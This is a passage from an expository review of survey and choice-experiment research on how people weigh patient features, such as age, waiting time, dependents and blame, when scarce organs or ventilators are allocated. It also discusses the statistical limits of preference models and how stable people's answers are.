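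If people prefer younger patients, lighter drinkers and patients without cancer, only nine of the 28 pairs required respondents to weigh one feature against another. In the other 19, one patient was at least as good on every feature. Perfectly consistent answers to those nine would show how a respondent ranked the features, such as age first, then drinking, then cancer, and whether drinking and cancer together outweighed age. They would not show how much more age counted than drinking. The sizes of the weights in this survey come from how often people departed from the majority's choice, which affects how the weights can be interpreted.

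### What the weights do not measure

The top patient has a score of 1 and the next has 0.236, so the model predicts that respondents comparing the two will choose the first about four times as often as the second. Freedman and colleagues warn that this does not make saving the first patient four times as important. People can agree almost unanimously on a choice even when the difference between the patients is trivial. If two patients are identical except that one is expected to live a month longer, and 99 people out of 100 choose that patient, the score ratio is 99 to 1, although none of them may think that a month matters much.

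To learn about importance, researchers would need to ask different questions, such as whether to save one patient of the top kind or two of another kind. Freedman and colleagues asked no such questions, so they used the scores only to break ties between plans that produce the same number of transplants. In their simulations, the order of the scores mattered far more than their size.

Weights also depend on the values that researchers choose to show. The weight of −2.42 for age reflects a gap of 40 years. If each year had the same effect, a survey comparing patients aged 30 and 50 would have found a weight of about −1.21. Age would then have counted for slightly less than skin cancer and much less than heavy drinking, even if everyone's views were the same. A statement such as "age was the most important feature" is therefore incomplete without the age range. The constant effect per year is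 also a guess, because a survey with two ages cannot show what happens between them. People might see little difference between 30 and 50 and a great deal between 50 and 70. Freedman and colleagues accept that a real exchange would need more than two values for each feature.

Another difficulty is that a weight mixes how much people care about a feature with how consistently they answer. Cousins and colleagues describe one way to derive the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a respondent forms an impression of each patient's claim, equal to V plus a random error, and picks the patient whose claim seems stronger. (The errors must follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution and have the same spread for all patients. Normally distributed errors give the closely related Thurstone–Mosteller model.) The survey records only her choices, so the model can estimate the size of her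 weights only relative to the size of her errors.

Two groups can agree that a year of life gained is worth half a year of waiting and still get different weights. Suppose one group answers carefully, and the model gives it weights of 0.2 for each year of life and 0.4 for each year waited. The other group is tired and makes errors twice as large, so its weights are 0.1 and 0.2. Between the 35-year-old, who gains ten more years, and the 65-year-old, who has waited three years longer, 69% of the careful group and 60% of the tired group choose the younger patient. The trade-off is the same in both groups because the larger errors halve both weights and leave their ratio unchanged. An analyst who compared the raw weights would wrongly conclude that the tired group cares half as much about both features. Ratios are therefore safer than raw weights for comparing surveys, although they don't help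 if people are more careless about one feature than another.

If a person always follows the same rule, their choices contain no errors and the best-fitting weights grow without limit. Pooling many people's answers creates a similar ambiguity. If 80% of answers favour the younger patient, every respondent may lean that way, or four-fifths may always choose the younger patient and the rest never do. Howard and colleagues planned to use a mixed logit model, which uses each person's set of answers to estimate how far weights vary between people.

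### When features do not simply add up

In the models so far, a feature's weight is the same whatever else is true of the patient. The earlier example of a patient convicted of child abuse shows why this can fail. Suppose each dependent has a weight of 0.3. Five children then add 1.5 to the patient's total, even if the patient's crime was abusing them. The model could subtract something for the conviction, but it would subtract the same amount whether the patient had one child or five. It needs an interaction, an extra weight that applies only when two features occur together. An interaction of −0.3 for each dependent of a convicted abuser would exactly cancel the credit for the children.

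The philosopher Shelly Kagan made this objection in 1988, long before anyone fitted such models to kidney patients. His article "The Additive Fallacy", cited in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), argues that the moral status of an act is not always the sum of separate contributions from its features, since how much one feature counts can depend on the others. If Kagan is right, the fixed weight that a survey estimates for each feature may not exist.

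The people Keswani and colleagues interviewed often reasoned in ways that a weighted sum cannot reproduce. One compared years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close. In a weighted sum, enough dependents can always make up for a shortfall in years. Another participant dismissed a two-year difference in waiting time as too small to consider, whereas a weighted sum gives it a fifth of the influence of a ten-year difference. A third gave waiting time more weight in one pair than in another because the patients in that pair were more alike in other respects. Still, some participants added up points for each patient, much as the models assume.

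Cousins and colleagues tried to build such habits into the model. Their version first converts each feature into points, using a rule it learns from the person's choices. The rule might give the same credit for any number of dependents, or give credit for waiting only after six years, and it can change with the value of one other feature. The model then adds the points and compares the patients with a logistic function, as before. The researchers fitted a separate model to each of 55 people who had made many choices between kidney patients.

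For one participant, the years of life a transplant would add mattered only when the patient had no dependents, and the first dependent counted for much more than the second. An ordinary logistic model correctly identified dependents and drinking as this person's main concerns but missed both patterns. It still predicted 76% of the choices held back for testing, compared with 78% for the new model. Average accuracy was also close, at 90% for both models in one group of participants, and 89% for the logistic model and 90% for the new model in the other.

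High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has captured someone's reasons. Most pairs are easy enough that several different rules give the same answer, and the mistakes affect particular kinds of patient. Here, a rule based on the ordinary model would have given parents credit for extra years of life that the participant thought irrelevant to their claim. Cousins and colleagues tested their method more directly on simulated decision-makers whose rules they had written. The new model predicted 89% of the simulated choices on average, against 85% for the ordinary one. It also recovered the built-in thresholds of the simulated decision-maker they describe in detail.

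Researchers can avoid some of these errors by including interactions from the start, but six features form 15 pairs and ten form 45, and each pair might need its own weight. Estimating all these weights takes many more answers than most people will give, so someone has to decide which interactions are plausible enough to test.

### Choosing which pairs to show

Freedman and colleagues had only eight patients, so they could show everyone every pair. Six features with five values each would make 15,625 patients and about 122 million pairs. With that many pairs, researchers can draw some at random or try to pick the most informative ones.

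A pair is most informative about a weight when the feature differs a lot between the patients but the choice is hard to predict. In a logistic model, the information from one answer is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of choosing the first patient. An evenly split pair gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a pair that splits 90 to 10 gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the feature differs by the same amount in both pairs, almost three answers to the 90-to-10 pair provide as much information as one answer to the evenly split pair.

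Researchers can't tell which pairs are balanced without already knowing something about the weights. Howard and colleagues therefore planned to start from guesses about whether each feature counts for or against a patient, try out the resulting questions on 100 people, and use the pilot estimates to design the main survey. They chose questions to minimize the expected errors in the weights. Such a design is efficient only if the pilot estimates are roughly right. The survey may also lack the pairs needed to separate the effects of features that researchers assumed would not interact.

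Adaptive selection, which computer scientists call active learning, chooses each question based on the respondent's earlier answers. Take the respondent who values ten years of life at about five years of waiting. An adaptive survey might start with a gap of eight years in waiting, for which she would choose the patient who has waited longer. It would then try gaps of four and six years, halving the range of possible trade-offs with each answer. But if she misread the first question and chose the other patient, a simple version of the survey would next try gaps of twelve and ten years and never get back to five.

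Practical methods allow for some mistakes in people's answers. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested one such method with people recruited online, asking how critical care beds should be allocated during the COVID-19 pandemic. Respondents compared whole policies instead of patients. The researchers simulated 25 policies with British data, which gave 300 possible pairs, and described each policy by 16 features, such as the number of life-years saved and the chances of survival in six age groups. The algorithm kept track of every set of weights compatible with a person's answers, allowing for a limited amount of error. It then chose the next question to make its eventual recommendation as good as possible under the least favourable of those sets.

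Each of the 193 participants in the final analysis answered ten adaptive questions and ten random ones, with the two sets in random order and a few unrelated puzzles in between. The researchers worked out which policy to recommend from each set of answers and asked the participant to choose between the two. Of the 155 people who had a preference, 94 chose the policy from the adaptive questions and 61 chose the policy from the random ones. This is good evidence that ten well-chosen questions can produce a policy people prefer to one from ten random questions, but weaker evidence about the weights, since a method can recommend an acceptable policy from inaccurate weights. Johnston and colleagues also don't claim that the recommended policy was any participant's favourite among the 25 policies.

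Adaptive questions can lose their advantage when people don't behave as the method assumes. In their study of active learning, Keswani and colleagues simulated people with known weights and compared random questions with two adaptive methods. One method picks the pair for which the current model's prediction is least certain. The other, a Bayesian method, assigns a probability to every possible set of weights and picks the pair whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about them. Each simulated person answered up to 50 questions.

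The researchers first made people change their minds partway through, as some interviewees had done while explaining their reasons. With five features, the Bayesian method overtook random questions within about 20 more answers, even when the person switched to entirely new weights. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the survey, and sometimes did worse. Both methods had used their early questions to estimate weights the person no longer held, and they kept relying on those answers to choose new questions.

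The adaptive methods also lost most or all of their lead when the simulated people followed if–then rules, relied on many interactions, or used facts that the survey did not describe. This happened because the methods chose pairs to best pin down a set of additive weights, which these people did not have. When people had stable weights but sometimes made random errors in comparing two patients, the Bayesian method still learned faster than random questioning did. But when the weights themselves shifted randomly from one question to the next, neither adaptive method helped much.

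All of these results come from simulated respondents, so they show what could go wrong but not how often it does. Johnston and colleagues' experiment suggests that real people are consistent enough for adaptive questions to help over ten answers, though most of the simulated surveys were much longer. Adaptive questioning has another drawback, which neither study measured directly. Keswani and colleagues cite earlier work showing that answers collected this way are tied to the model that chose the questions. If a researcher later suspects that dependents count for less when a patient has mistreated them, the survey may have rarely included such patients, because asking about them would not have helped fit the original model.

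## What weights have surveys of the public found?

Freedman and colleagues used only three features and eight patients. Other researchers have run choice experiments about allocating kidneys, organs in general and ventilators, with more features and broader samples. Their respondents generally favoured patients who would benefit more from treatment. The results differ much more on how far waiting time, youth or urgent need can outweigh that benefit, partly because the researchers designed their surveys differently.

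### Weights for ventilators and kidneys

The most recent of the large experiments concerns ventilators. In August 2023, Keßler and Krumpal (2025), in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, asked 1,998 people in North America and Europe to imagine sitting on an ethics committee with one ventilator and two patients, both of whom would almost certainly die without it. A computer drew the patients' eight features at random, so the researchers could estimate each feature's effect by averaging over the others. They used a linear model, so the results are in percentage points.

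| Change in the patient | Effect on the chance of getting the ventilator |
|---|---|
| 50% chance of survival instead of 20% | +18.6 points |
| 80% chance of survival instead of 20% | +29.9 points |
| Aged 50 instead of 25 | −11.5 points |
| Aged 75 instead of 25 | −28.3 points |
| Has children | +9.4 points |
| Is vaccinated | +7.7 points |
| Does volunteer work | +3.8 points |
| Is overweight | −3 points |
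| Has a disability | −1 point (not significant) |
| Is already on the ventilator | No effect |

Survival and age look about equally important here, but which one counts for more depends on the patients being compared. Raising the chance of survival from 20% to 50% adds 18.6 points, but going from 50% to 80% adds only 11.3. Age has a larger effect in later years, subtracting 11.5 points between 25 and 50 and 16.8 between 50 and 75. Adding these effects together would put a 75-year-old with an 80% chance of survival about 5.5 points behind a 50-year-old with a 50% chance, but 13 points ahead of a 50-year-old with a 20% chance.

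The respondents were volunteers from an online panel, with an average age of 36 and 16 years of education, so they do not represent any country's public.

*Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?* (Clark, Leech and colleagues, 2012) surveyed people in the UK with a direct interest in kidney allocation: 908 patients, 113 healthcare professionals, 48 donors or relatives of deceased donors, and 41 carers. Each respondent made nine choices between two possible recipients. The researchers fitted a model to these choices and divided each weight by the weight for one year of waiting. The table shows how many extra years another patient would need to have waited to cancel out each advantage.

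| Advantage | All patients | Professionals | White patients | Ethnic minority patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue match that raises one-year kidney survival by one percentage point | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.2* |
| One more dependent | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Ten years younger | 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| No disease affecting life expectancy, instead of a moderate one | 0.0* | 4.5 | 0.1* | −0.9* |
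| Moderate disease affecting life expectancy, instead of a severe one | 15.3 | 19.4 | 15.9 | 10.3 |
| No disease affecting quality of life, instead of a moderate one | −2.7 | −1.8* | −2.4 | −5.1 |
| Moderate disease affecting quality of life, instead of a severe one | 4.2 | 9.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 |

*Not significantly different from zero.

Under the patients' weights, being 30 years younger is worth about 4.8 years of waiting, so the 35-year-old leads the 65-year-old who has waited three years longer by a little under two years. If the older patient also has two dependents, worth 2.9 years, the older patient goes ahead. Under the professionals' weights, the same age gap is worth about 14 years of waiting, and the younger patient still goes ahead even if the older one has two dependents.

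The model predicted only 63% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, so these averages leave out much of what influenced individual respondents. Some of the figures also extend beyond the range the survey asked about. Patients gave having a moderate disease, such as obesity, instead of a severe one, such as a stroke, the same weight as 15 years of waiting, but no patient described in the survey had waited more than ten.

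### Urgency and expected benefit

The patients in Keßler and Krumpal's experiment were all equally certain to die without treatment, so it measured how much people value benefit but not urgency. To separate the two, a survey has to vary how long each patient would live without a transplant as well as with one. Howard, Jan and colleagues did this in the Australian study they had planned in 2011, reported in *Community preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation* (2015). In the study, 2,051 people each chose between two patients in 30 scenarios. If one patient would die a year sooner without a transplant, the other had to live 1.49 years longer after a transplant to be equally likely to be chosen.

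This means respondents wanted something other than the most years of life, because someone who cared only about years gained would have given equal weight to a year lived without a transplant and a year lived with one. Suppose patient A would live one year without a transplant and 11 with one, while patient B would live five years without and 16 with. The transplant adds 10 years for A and 11 for B, so a rule that maximised years gained would choose B. By the Australian weights, A should get the organ, because A's four fewer years without a transplant count for about six years with one, which is more than B's five-year advantage.

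In Germany, Oedingen and colleagues followed focus groups with a choice experiment involving 1,028 members of the public, and concluded that medical urgency was of minor importance. But they measured urgency by the patient's chance of getting another organ offer, which differs from being close to death. A patient with a rare tissue type, for example, may have little chance of a second offer and still be fairly well. The result is a reason to doubt that people care about future offers, and it does not contradict the Australian result.

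A Dutch experiment supports counting both need and benefit. Reckers-droog, van Alphen and colleagues (2025), in *OP05 Societal Preferences For Prioritizing Patients*, asked 1,046 people to set priorities for scarce surgery. Respondents tended to favour patients whose quality of life was lower before surgery and patients whose quality of life would improve more. They also put breast cancer ahead of deafness and arthrosis of the knee. Because the survey named the conditions, respondents could apply their own ideas of how serious each one was.

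Direct questions don't show how people would choose between helping the sickest patients and helping those most likely to survive. In Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues' UK survey, 92.9% would give priority to patients with a better predicted chance of survival. In *Exploring Public Perspectives on Organ Donation in Makkah, Saudi Arabia*, 87.7% of 1,184 people preferred to donate to the sickest patients. The same person could give both answers, since neither question included the possibility that the sickest patient might be less likely to survive.

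People also distinguish between kinds of benefit. Quality of life after the transplant had one of the largest effects in the German public survey, ahead of the number of years gained. The pattern was similar in *Setting Organ Allocation Priorities* (2023), a choice experiment with 285 German transplant patients and relatives. Its weights imply that about 62% would choose a patient who would gain ten years over an otherwise identical patient who would gain five, and that about 81% would choose a patient who would have a moderate quality of life over one who would have a bad quality of life. Gaining 15 years instead of ten made almost no difference. But "bad" is an extreme description, and a survey that compared only moderate with good would have found that quality of life hardly mattered to these respondents.

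### Waiting time

Longer waiting counted in a patient's favour in the UK, Australian and Dutch experiments. In *Healthcare professional and community preferences in deceased donor kidney allocation*, Sypek, Howell and colleagues (2021) asked 1,082 members of the Australian public about principles instead of patients. They used best–worst scaling, in which people see several short lists and pick the most and least important item on each. The researchers used the answers to score 29 principles from 0 to 100, and priority for those who had waited longest came first with a score of 100.

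Waiting time had no significant effect among the German patients and relatives, but their survey used waits of three weeks, three months and three years, while Clark and colleagues' waits ran to ten years. The German survey also covered all organs. A kidney patient can usually survive on dialysis during a long wait, which is rarely possible for someone who needs a heart, so waiting may mean different things in the two surveys.

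Elalouf, Pliskin and Kogut (2020), in *Attitudes, knowledge, and preferences of the Israeli public regarding the allocation*, had a survey institute telephone 604 Jewish adults in Israel. When asked for the most important criterion, 51% named the prospect of medical benefit and 21% named waiting time. They then chose between a patient with a 70% chance of a successful transplant who had waited four years and one with a 90% chance who had waited one year. Of the respondents, 45% chose the second patient and 39% chose the first, a difference small enough to be due to chance. As a group, they therefore treated 20 percentage points of success as worth roughly three years of waiting.

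The UK patients' weights imply that one point of kidney survival is worth 1.4 years of waiting. At that rate, 20 points would be worth 28 years, about nine times the Israeli figure. The surveys differed too much for this to show that British patients care nine times as much about success. The largest gap the UK patients saw was four points, between 86% and 90%, and the survey called the matches "perfect", "favourable" and "non-favourable", which may have influenced them more than the percentages did. They were also judging whether a kidney would last a year, while the Israeli survey mentioned only a successful transplant.

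### Age

Younger patients had an advantage in nearly every experiment, though not in every comparison between two ages. The surveys by Howard and colleagues and by Oedingen and colleagues both described how long patients would live after a transplant separately from their age, and respondents still preferred younger patients. In Germany, age had a larger effect than years gained. These results are evidence that people do not treat youth only as a sign of more years to come, but they aren't conclusive, because respondents may not have believed the stated figures.

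Israel looks like an exception. In a survey there by Elalouf and colleagues, 71.5% of respondents had no preference between a 30-year-old and a 45-year-old, and 24% named age as the least important criterion. Elalouf and colleagues suggest that Israel's long life expectancy or its history of losing young people in wars might explain this. A simpler explanation is that the patients were only 15 years apart and both fairly young. In the ventilator experiment, even the gap between ages 25 and 50 had only a moderate effect. The Israeli respondents could also decline to choose, and the quarter who did choose favored the 30-year-old by four to one. If the survey had forced a choice, the same opinions would have produced a measurable preference for the young.

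The German patients and relatives put 25-year-olds ahead of 40-year-olds and 70-year-olds, but treated 55-year-olds no differently from 25-year-olds. The paper's explanation is that many respondents were in their fifties and may have identified with the 55-year-old. That does not explain why a 40-year-old should get lower priority than a 55-year-old, so the result may be partly noise.

People who discussed the question instead of answering a survey also favored the young. In *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens*, participants considered how to break ties for critical care in a pandemic. Priority for the youngest was a preferred tiebreaker, and random selection was a last resort.

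### Dependents, blame and social contribution

Having dependents raised a patient's priority in all three experiments that included it. Having children was worth 9.4 points in choices about who gets a ventilator. UK kidney patients treated each dependent as equivalent to 1.4 years of waiting, and caring responsibilities raised a patient's priority in Australia. The experiments agree even though people disagree widely when researchers ask whether dependents should count, because an average weight can be positive without consensus. If 40% of respondents slightly favour parents and the rest ignore children, the rest split evenly between parents and others, and the average still favours parents.

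According to *Ethics of allocation of donor organs*, studies consistently find that the public wants patients' responsibility for their illness to count against them. The German public gave responsibility one of the three largest weights, but evidence from elsewhere is less uniform. In Makkah, 45% preferred to donate to non-smokers, but 49% said smoking was not important. Most participants in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* thought that lower past alcohol use should give a patient priority. Livers are a special case, though, because drinking is a common cause of liver failure and might also damage the new organ.

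Clark and colleagues could not estimate a weight for blame because they dropped self-inflicted illness as a feature. People in their pilot study had ranked it highly, but doctors advised that alcohol and drugs rarely cause kidney failure. The missing weight therefore does not show how patients would have chosen.

Future behaviour can matter more than past behaviour. The German patients and relatives gave by far the most weight to compliance, or whether a patient follows medical instructions. The estimates imply that about 92% would choose a patient who always complied over an otherwise identical one who rarely did. Lacking social support also counted against a patient more than gaining five years instead of ten did. Patients who miss medication can lose the organ, but *Setting Organ Allocation Priorities* also describes a moral reason for valuing compliance: transplant patients often see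 an organ as a gift, and regard people who lose one through carelessness as undeserving.

Contributions to society have smaller weights. Volunteering added 3.8 points in the ventilator experiment, and vaccination added 7.7, although people may have favoured vaccinated patients partly because they blamed unvaccinated patients for being ill. Results for organ donor registration are mixed. The German public gave registration little weight, and priority for registered donors scored 50 or less in Australia. In Israel, where the official points system rewards registration, 44% called it the least important criterion. Yet 36% of the same people chose a registered 40-year-old over an unregistered 20-year-old, while 20% chose the 20-year-old.

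Israelis preferred an unregistered patient who had waited four years to a registered one who had waited one year, by 53% to 23%. The official system would have ranked the registered patient first, with 2.48 points to 1.92.

None of these choice experiments included a criminal record, so they provide no weight for it. Answers to direct questions suggest that most people would give it none. In Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues' *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, most respondents considered past crime, future crime and future contributions to society irrelevant. Only 21.2% would use a prediction of how much a patient will contribute, slightly fewer than would use a prediction of crime.

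### Where the public, patients and clinicians differ

The clearest comparison of the public with clinicians comes from Australia, because Sypek and colleagues gave both groups the same 29 principles. Of the six principles that scored above 90 with the public, five concerned fairness or need: priority for those who had waited longest, were hardest to match or were sickest, and equal access regardless of gender or wealth. The 206 professionals' top principle was matching the longest-lasting kidneys to the patients likely to live longest, followed by maximising survival. The scores run from 0 to 100 within each group, so the groups can be compared on how they ordered the principles but not on how much each principle mattered to them.

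The public gave weight to benefit, scoring maximising survival at 89 and maximising quality of life at 93. The survey did not measure how many years of life people would give up for equal access. Some respondents wrote that they felt unable to make such decisions and would rather leave them to doctors.

In the UK, professionals gave youth three times as much weight as patients did. Professionals also favoured people with no additional disease affecting life expectancy over those with a moderate one, while patients did not distinguish between the two. Clark and colleagues suggest this may be because many patients had moderate diseases themselves. That might also explain why patients preferred a recipient with mild asthma to one with no such illness.

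Clark and colleagues report further differences, but their significance tests are hard to reconcile with their estimates. They find that professionals valued dependents significantly more than patients did (1.56 years of waiting against 1.43), yet the 95% confidence interval for professionals, 0.72 to 2.41, easily includes the patients' figure. For severe diseases affecting quality of life, the test shows no difference, although professionals' weight was twice as large and the intervals do not overlap. The intervals support the differences in the weights for age and moderate disease, and probably the difference for severe disease too. The survey included only 41 carers and 48 donors or relatives, too few to show much about how those groups differ from patients.

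Experts in Israel were closer to the public. *Israeli Medical Experts’ Knowledge, Attitudes, and Preferences in Allocating Donor Organs* describes interviews with 25 people involved in allocation, most of them doctors. Thirteen named prognosis as the most important criterion and six named waiting time, almost the same proportions as in the public survey. But 13 expected the public to name waiting time as most important, and only two expected it to name prognosis.

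The largest gap between the experts and the public appeared when respondents chose between a registered donor with a 70% chance of finding another kidney soon and an unregistered patient with a 30% chance. The unregistered patient was chosen by 76% of the experts and 36% of the public. The experts may have understood better what missing this kidney would mean for that patient. There were only 25 experts, so smaller differences are unreliable. For example, their 60% to 40% preference for the patient with the longer wait over the one with the better chance of success was 15 people against 10.

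Patients' views may depend on whether they have already had a transplant. In the German survey, gaining ten years instead of five had a weight of 0.71 among people who had received an organ, but 0.35 among people still waiting, which was not significantly different from zero. The paper suggests that people on the list are more concerned with escaping their present condition. That is plausible, but finding a significant result in one small group and not in another does not show that the groups differ.

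White and ethnic minority patients in the UK disagreed most clearly about tissue matching. White patients valued each point of kidney survival gained from a better match as much as 1.5 years of waiting, while minority patients gave it almost no value. Clark and colleagues note that fewer people from ethnic minorities donate organs, so patients from those groups are less likely to find a close match and lose out when kidneys are allocated by matching. The minority sample had fewer than 100 people. White patients were overrepresented, making up 92% of the respondents who gave their ethnicity but about 80% of UK kidney patients, so the combined weights for "all patients" mostly reflect white patients' preferences.

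The public is divided too. Sypek and colleagues looked for groups of people with similar answers and found three. About 29% cared most about treating people equally, 42% about helping those who were worst off, and 30% about survival and giving priority to the young. People over 50 were more likely to be in the last group, the opposite of what we would expect if they answered out of self-interest. This group's priorities were also much closer to the professionals' than to the other two groups'.

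## Do people's choices reliably show what they value?

In most surveys about organ allocation, each person answers each question once. Researchers who fit a logistic model to the answers assume that people make random errors, but a single answer can't show how common those errors are. It also can't show whether the person would answer differently next week for a good reason.

### Asking the same question again

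Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruited 30 people online for one study and 82 for another. Participants chose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs in each session. Six pairs appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. Many participants dropped out, so the results come from the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who answered at least half of the questions.

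Response stability is how often a person gives their most frequent answer. Someone who picks the same patient in eight sessions out of ten has a stability of 80%. The lowest possible figure is 50%, but a person who tossed a coin every time would average about 62% over ten answers, because one patient usually gets more than half the picks by chance.

The researchers designed three of the repeated pairs to be easy and three to divide people. The table shows one easy pair from the second study, followed by the three that divided people.

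| Patient A | Patient B | Answers favouring A | Average stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 20 years, 2 elderly dependents, waited 5 years, can work 30 hours a week, normal weight | Gains 5 years, no dependents, waited 3 years, can work 40 hours, overweight | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gains 25 years, 2 dependents, waited 5 years, 10 hours, normal weight | Gains 20 years, 1 dependent, waited 7 years, 30 hours, overweight | 63.2% | 85.8% |
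| Gains 10 years, 1 dependent, waited 5 years, 20 hours, underweight | Gains 20 years, no dependents, waited 3 years, 40 hours, obese | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Gains 5 years, no dependents, waited 7 years, 20 hours, normal weight | Gains 10 years, 2 dependents, waited 3 years, 30 hours, obese | 71.9% | 87.9% |

The other two easy pairs also had stability above 99%. In the first study, only one of the pairs meant to divide people did so, and its stability was about 90%.

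Two answers from the same person conflict more often than a stability of 86% suggests. The averages and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report imply that someone asked twice about one of these divisive pairs would have given different answers about 17% to 20% of the time. Consistency also varied widely between people. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six pairs, while some split their answers to a divisive pair evenly.

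Accidental selections explain little of this. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs. There is also no evidence that people were rushing. On the divisive pairs, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took a median of eight seconds, compared with six for the others. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain it either, because the patients in the table's easy pair differ on all five features, as they do in the divisive pairs.

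People's choices were, however, less stable when the decision was closer. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights and used them to add up the points for each patient. For the divisive pairs, the correlation between stability and the gap between the two totals was 0.43. The study was not designed to establish causes, but a logistic model predicts the same pattern for someone whose weights never change. If the model gives a person an 80% chance of choosing the younger patient, that person should choose the older one in a fifth of the sessions.

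Inconsistent answers on close decisions are therefore compatible with such models, but they make the models harder to fit, because the most informative pairs are also the ones people answer least consistently.

### Error, a change of mind, or no settled view

Suppose a respondent compares the 35-year-old with the 65-year-old in ten sessions and picks the younger patient eight times. Her stability is 80% regardless of which two sessions she picked the older patient in. If they were the third and seventh, those answers could be lapses, but if they were the ninth and tenth, she may have changed her mind.

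Repeating a question both within a session and in a later one can help distinguish random errors from changes of mind. Random errors should make answers conflict as often within a session as between sessions a week apart. If someone has changed their mind between sessions, their answers within each session should mostly agree, and related choices should change too. For example, someone who now cares more about waiting time should start to favour long-waiting patients in other pairs, and should be able to say why.

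A person with no settled view on which of two patients to treat would probably split her answers more evenly, be easily swayed by wording, and toss a coin if she could. But so might someone who had judged the patients exactly equal. Researchers could tell these two people apart by slightly improving one patient's claim. One more year of life for the younger patient should settle the choice for someone who judged them equal, but it may make no difference to someone who doesn't know how to weigh youth against time spent waiting.

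Boerstler and colleagues looked for changes of mind by fitting a separate model to each session. Each model then predicted the person's choice for every possible pair of patients, 5.76 million of them in the second study, and the researchers counted how often two models agreed. These are the average results for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees:

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
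|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Simulated person who always follows one rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Different people, all sessions combined | 75.2% | 73.4% |

The simulated person's weights never change, so its two models differ only because each learns from just 60 answers. Real people's models agreed less often, and Boerstler and colleagues take this as evidence that participants changed how they made decisions. But the simulated person also never made mistakes. Someone with constant weights who occasionally made mistakes would also have models that agreed less often, because mistakes make each session's model less accurate. A better comparison would have given the simulated person the same rate of mistakes as each participant.

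The table's gap of about six percentage points understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. Each model used to compare different people learned from up to ten sessions, while each model used to compare a person with herself learned from only one and was therefore less reliable.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger study by the Duke group, analysed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions of 60 pairs of patients, each patient described by eight features. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when more features were in conflict. Only about a third of those who passed the attention checks completed three sessions, so those who stayed may have been more conscientious than most.

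This study has better evidence that constant random error wasn't the only influence on people's answers, because it found two patterns that constant weights with constant errors would not produce. Models from two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, although the correlation was only −0.12. For the least stable participants, a model trained on one session also made more mistakes the further ahead it predicted, in three of the four tests.

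People might still have become more careless instead of changing their minds. To check, researchers could train a model on the last session and use it to predict answers in the earlier ones. If the weights people gave to patient features had drifted, the predictions should be less accurate for earlier sessions. If people had only become more careless, their earliest answers should be the easiest to predict.

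The researchers also divided participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the agreement between their session models. Because of how the researchers drew the lines, about half of the participants had to count as unstable on each measure, so the sizes of the groups don't show how common instability is. But the groups did behave differently:

- **Stable answers (196 people).** These participants came to rely on fewer features over time, whether or not their session models agreed.
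- **Unstable answers but similar models (55 people).** They used many features throughout and barely changed how much each one counted, which looks like random error on close decisions.
- **Unstable answers and changing models (153 people).** They also used many features, but the importance of each one shifted from session to session. They answered faster than the group of 55, so they may have been paying less attention, or they may have judged each pair afresh.

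The participants who came to use fewer features may have grown tired and looked only at what mattered most to them, in which case their early answers are the better guide to their values. Or they may have worked out, after many decisions, what they cared about, in which case their later answers are the better guide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle this, even over several sessions, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

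### When people may toss a coin

Participants in the repeated-question studies had to pick one of the patients. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of this requirement. About 120 people judged the same 15 pairs of kidney patients, who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. Half had to choose a patient, and half could toss a coin instead.

| Group | Answers for the more popular patient | Answers for the less popular patient | Coin tosses |
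|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
| Could toss a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

When people deciding which of two patients should get a kidney could toss a coin instead, they did so 30% of the time. Researchers often assume that people are indecisive only when two options seem equal to them. If that were true, coin-tossers forced to choose would split evenly, and the more popular patient would get 77% of the answers. Among people who had to choose, that patient got 83%, which implies that about 71% of the would-be coin-tossers picked the more popular patient. Many of them apparently leaned towards one patient but didn't think the difference should decide who got the kidney.

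McElfresh and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between the groups, but their test treats each person's 15 answers as if they came from 15 different people, so the evidence is weaker than it appears. Offering a coin toss also did not change which patient was more popular in any of the 15 pairs.

The option to toss a coin did change the size of the majority. In one pair, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient, but when people could toss a coin, only 35 of 62 picked that patient. McElfresh and colleagues describe a similar result for two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Almost everyone who had to choose picked the lighter drinker, while most people who could toss a coin did so. A model based on the forced choices would give one drink a week a large weight, so a patient could be denied a kidney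 over a difference that most respondents would have left to chance.

In a second experiment, the researchers tried to find out when people choose to toss a coin. One group of 132 people judged 40 random pairs with the option of tossing a coin, and another 132 judged the same pairs without it. The researchers wrote five models of indecision. Each model gives a score to choosing A, choosing B and tossing a coin. The chance of each answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the three scores.

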